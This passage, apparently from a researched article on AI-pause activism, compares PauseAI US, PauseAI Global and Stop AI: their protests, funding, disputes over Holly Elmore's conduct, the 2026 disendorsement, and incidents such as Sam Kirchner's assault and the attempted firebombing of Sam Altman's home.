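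Elmore's argument is stronger on campaigning, because asking for a pause early is different from pausing early. But PauseAI US is asking for a pause now and would presumably accept one, so Shulman's point about timing still applies to its demand.

### A protest at Meta and a nonprofit in California

On 29 September 2023, Elmore organised a protest outside Meta's office in San Francisco, where volunteers had picketed OpenAI in May. She objected to Meta letting anyone download its language models, because a company can't recall a model once people have copies. PauseAI lists the protest as unofficial, and its turnout is uncertain.

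PauseAI US registered as a public benefit nonprofit in California on 24 January 2024, about three weeks before PauseAI Global established its Dutch foundation. The international PauseAI was then still an online group without a legal body, so the American organisation did not break away from an international one.

An American charity could offer donors in the United States tax relief on their gifts, and could receive money that some of them keep in accounts that pay out only to registered charities. This explains the separate legal body but not its separate leadership. When a reader asked in 2026 why PauseAI US was a different organisation, PauseAI Global's staff deferred the question to Maxime Fournes, the chief executive, who was on leave.

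### OpenAI and the Pentagon, February 2024

Elmore's best-known early protest took place outside OpenAI's office on 12 February 2024, less than three weeks after the registration. She had planned it about six weeks ahead as a general protest against the company. OpenAI then relaxed its rules on military use, and news of a contract with the Pentagon followed.

Elmore later explained that every protest has a "big ask", which is always to pause AI, and may also have a "small ask" that gives journalists a reason to write about it that week. Here the small ask was for OpenAI to reverse the change. This seems to have worked, as PauseAI lists at least three articles about the protest after a long period with hardly any coverage.

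Elmore's press release contained a serious error. It said OpenAI had changed its charter, which sets out the company's guiding principles. OpenAI had only changed its usage policy, which tells customers what they may do with its products. Elmore said she had mixed up the two terms. She spent hours tracking down copies to correct, added a note where she had changed the text, and told the protesters in their group chat.

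Mikhail Samin, who attended the protest, was not satisfied. In *An EA used deceptive messaging to advance her project*, Samin (2024) asked effective altruists to create some mechanism against plans like this. His main complaint, rather than the word "charter", was that the policy change revealed much less than the protest suggested. He argued that if OpenAI had wanted to do something bad for the Pentagon, it could have signed a separate agreement without changing the policy for its public products. He also said he had warned Elmore beforehand that her message could mislead people.

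Elmore found the accusation of deception very hurtful. She answered that PauseAI US was not an effective altruist organisation and did not need that community's approval. She later conceded that some of her wording had implied OpenAI was being hypocritical, and that she should have removed it once she knew that only the usage policy had changed.

Samin was right that a change in customer rules is weak evidence of military plans. But people can reasonably object to an AI company working for the Pentagon at all. Deception also requires intent, and overwork is a more likely explanation, since Elmore was still handling the media almost alone. She decided that her first employee would check all future communications.

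### Three employees and the US Congress

By the summer of 2026, PauseAI US had three employees: Elmore; Felix De Simone, who had previously organised climate canvassing; and Alvaro Cuba, who raises money. Elmore's appeal *Thoughts on my relationship to EA* gives a projected annual budget of $440,000 and a fundraising goal of $1 million for 2026. PauseAI Global had spent less than $600,000 in three years, and the American organisation's projected annual budget is almost three quarters of that sum.

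PauseAI US gets its money from donations, including one of $90,000 through Manifund. It also competed for votes in the Effective Altruism Forum's donation election, in which users choose charities to support. Elmore argued in *Please vote for PauseAI US in the Donation Election* that the group needed the money more than a larger animal welfare fund did, because many charitable funders exclude political organisations.

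Cuba said the top priority was getting volunteers across the country to meet with congressional offices in their home districts. The organisation also supports local volunteer groups and works with the media. PauseAI Global's chapters lobby their own parliaments, but their volunteers can't lobby members of Congress as constituents. PauseAI US wants a treaty but expects to do most of its good by making more moderate safety measures politically possible.

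A reader of PauseAI Global's 2026 funding appeal liked its strategy but had not donated, mainly because it did not operate in the United States or China. He guessed that a treaty was three times as likely to succeed if it started with American policymakers as with Australian ones, but admitted that he had no evidence for the number. Volunteers in Australia replied that other governments can put pressure on both countries. Neutral countries such as Indonesia or Singapore might also propose terms that neither the United States nor China would see as surrender.

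The Australians have a point, but a treaty without the United States would not bind most of the leading labs. PauseAI Global therefore depends on PauseAI US, which it doesn't control.

### One name for two organisations

Elmore describes PauseAI as the name of the whole movement and her organisation as its official American branch. PauseAI Global's charter treats PauseAI US as independent, but in early 2026 PauseAI Global still listed Elmore among its chapter leaders and gave PauseAI US as an example of a national organisation in its network.

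The shared name caused more trouble in April 2026, when somebody tried to firebomb Sam Altman's home in San Francisco. Fortune linked the 20-year-old suspect to posts on PauseAI's Discord server, including one from December 2025 that read "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." The server belongs to the international group, but Fortune's article opened with a photograph of Elmore at a demonstration on Capitol Hill. PauseAI Global called the attacks on Altman "morally wrong" in *Respectful dialogue will create the conditions for an AI pause*.

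Few readers of a news story will check which PauseAI runs a chat server. As a commenter on the funding appeal pointed out, what either organisation does reflects on the other, and disclaimers will not prevent that unless one of them changes its name.

### The complaints of summer 2026

Da Rui and Fournes (2026) began their appeal, *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, with a disclaimer that described PauseAI US as "a distinct entity with a different leadership team and approach". They said little else about the organisation. Dave Kasten, who works in AI safety, objected on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum. He thought nobody could judge PauseAI Global without understanding the conduct of PauseAI US. He also wanted more openness about how the two organisations had developed together, especially in an appeal for money.

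Kasten also had a personal grievance. He said Elmore had repeatedly attacked him on Twitter for attending a conference that Anthropic employees also attended, compared him to a supporter of slavery and speculated about his motives. He said she had also attacked the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, Amanda Askell of Anthropic, and people at an organisation that lobbies Congress on AI safety. He said he had asked both PauseAI organisations several times to oppose these attacks, and both had refused.

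PauseAI US could not easily dismiss its director's tweets as private opinions, because Elmore had written that "my tweets do represent the worldview PauseAI US is trying to evince".

Cuba, answering for PauseAI US, denied that the tweets were its top priority. He agreed with Elmore that working for an AI company is personally wrong, and said this applied to the sales and design teams too. He argued that some scepticism is useful because people who join these companies mostly get praise on Twitter. Another commenter called this a dishonest deflection because Cuba had not addressed the attacks on individuals. Cuba had first joined the discussion to offer to speak with a possible donor, which led someone to joke about PauseAI US raising money under PauseAI Global's post.

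PauseAI Global's staff first told Kasten that there was a lot to cover and they would work through the comments, and he replied that this sounded like customer service. The staff then said that the history of the two groups was not central to their appeal, which was already very long. They promised to say more about it and asked for a few days. Kasten thanked them but said he had very little expectation of a real answer and hoped to be proven wrong.

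Other readers were less critical of Elmore. One spent a while reading her Twitter account, liked much of it and considered donating. Another, like Elmore, had taken the tweet that started the quarrel as a sign that Kasten was friendly with AI companies, although Kasten had explained that it was a joke.

### PauseAI Global breaks with Elmore

By early September, PauseAI Global had gone much further than its staff had in June, with Fournes emailing supporters that PauseAI "officially disendorses current PauseAI US leadership". A recipient posted the email on LessWrong under the title *PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US*, and a long argument followed.

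Fournes's stated reason was that PauseAI criticises harmful actions and condemns attacks on people's character. The email described such attacks as "not aligned with our fundamental commitment to nonviolence". It also argued that campaigners should make it easy for people to change their minds, because the AI safety community was starting to come round to a pause.

Elmore rejects that approach. She had written that "It's wrong to work for the AI companies and it's wrong to defend them," and that there was no right way to tell people so. A commenter summarised her case as being that the situation is an emergency, that people can easily ignore polite criticism, that an angry confrontation may be the first step towards changing someone's mind, and that public call-outs bring in donations and recruits.

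The last claim is the easiest to test, but the discussion contained no figures, only some anecdotal evidence of lost recruits. One person said they had hesitated to join PauseAI UK because they assumed it endorsed Elmore's approach, and that they had spoken to quite a few others with similar thoughts. Another had disliked PauseAI for about a year because of the American group. Both commented on a forum where many people already disliked Elmore, so their accounts don't show what the wider public thinks.

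Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought PauseAI Global had legitimate reasons to leave. He wrote that in its place he would be "frantic to sever ties" and would probably change his own group's name. But he did not endorse all of its reasoning, and several others thought the reasoning was bad. They argued that it is absurd to call criticism of someone's character a form of violence, and that people need to judge whether the heads of AI companies are trustworthy.

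They were right about the principle as written, because a campaign to restrain OpenAI can hardly avoid asking whether its chief executive keeps promises. One commenter suggested a better rule, that organisations should report what a company promised and did, and leave judging people's character to individuals. PauseAI Global could follow that rule and still break with Elmore.

The hardest disagreement was over Elmore's call for something like the Nuremberg trials for AI company employees. Critics took this to mean punishing people under laws passed after the fact, and some thought it would give researchers inside the companies a strong reason to oppose a pause. Oliver Habryka, who defended the idea of trials, answered that asking a court to judge someone is the opposite of violence, and that he wanted prosecutions under existing law. The idea of a trial isn't extreme if these companies really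 are endangering everyone, but it would be hard to ask their safety researchers for help while promising to prosecute them.

Fournes wrote in the email that PauseAI looked forward to working with people in the United States, but American volunteers now had to decide which organisation to join. One commenter proposed that Elmore give the name to PauseAI Global and start a group with a more combative name. Others thought a harsh group and a friendly one could help each other if the public could tell them apart.

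### Stop AI and the locked doors

Elmore was harsh only in words, and both PauseAI organisations kept their protests legal. Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter, who met through PauseAI, wanted to use civil disobedience, which its rules did not allow, and they founded Stop AI in 2024. Reichstadter had earlier gone two weeks without food in a protest over climate change and spent 28 hours on top of a bridge in Washington in a protest over abortion rights (Morgan, 2026).

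| | PauseAI Global | PauseAI US | Stop AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand | A pause until AI is safe | The same | A permanent ban on human-level and superhuman AI |
| Protest | Legal | Legal | Nonviolent but sometimes illegal |
| AI company staff | Criticises what they do | Also condemns them personally | Blocks their doors |

PauseAI obeyed the law mainly out of concern for its reputation. Stop AI argued that nonviolent resistance has often succeeded quickly once enough people took part. Stop AI's members blocked the entrance to OpenAI's offices several times, and Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI* records three arrests in February 2025.

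Prosecution partly served the purpose of Stop AI's activists. In November 2025, an investigator from the public defender's office walked on stage during an event in San Francisco and served Sam Altman with a subpoena to appear at their trial. Stop AI said the trial would be the first in which a jury was asked about the threat of extinction from AI.

That same month, Kirchner walked out of a planning meeting, reportedly because he thought the group was softening its message. According to Matthew Hall, the group's new leader, Kirchner later came back for access to its funds, hit Hall several times when he was refused, and said that "the non-violence ship has sailed for me". Kirchner apologised, but Stop AI expelled him, and he disappeared. A member warned the police that he might be a danger to AI company staff, and OpenAI locked down its offices. The group knew of no specific threat, and no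 attack followed. Friends said he had been under great stress and feared that AI would harm his sister. He was still missing in July 2026.

PauseAI condemned his actions and said it had no affiliation with him or Stop AI. Reichstadter had left Stop AI that August after internal disputes, according to Morgan, though the group told Fortune that it had removed both founders. Stop AI's remaining organisers started talking more about jobs and surveillance and less about everyone dying. At a vigil at the end of 2025, they prayed for the people who work at AI companies.

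It would be unfair to treat Kirchner as proof that civil disobedience leads to violence. PauseAI forbids breaking the law, but the suspect in the attack on Altman's home had posted on its server, so its strict protest rules did not keep it out of the news either. Both groups attract some people who believe the world is about to end, and a code of conduct can't do much for those who are in despair.

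Stop AI's members have faced harsher penalties for their protests. On 14 August 2026 Wynd Kaufmyn, a 69-year-old retired teacher, began a seven-day jail term for helping to chain and lock OpenAI's doors and refusing to leave. IBTimes UK's *'Regain Your Humanity'* (2026) reports that she is believed to be the first person jailed for protesting against AI. Kaufmyn said she was willing to go to prison to "sound the alarm".

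Hunger strikes can also show urgency, and they don't require breaking the law. On 2 December 2026, 22-year-old Elliot Callender was on the tenth day of a hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters. Pho (2026) saw a gap between AI safety advocates' urgency and their openness to drastic measures in *From hunger strikes to human barricades*.

A commenter in the LessWrong argument had similarly argued that people who hear that AI companies may kill them, and then hear a mild proposal for debate and advocacy, tend to conclude that the speaker doesn't believe the warning. Another suggested boycotts and lawsuits, which would be combative enough to look serious but would probably put off fewer onlookers than Elmore's tweets.
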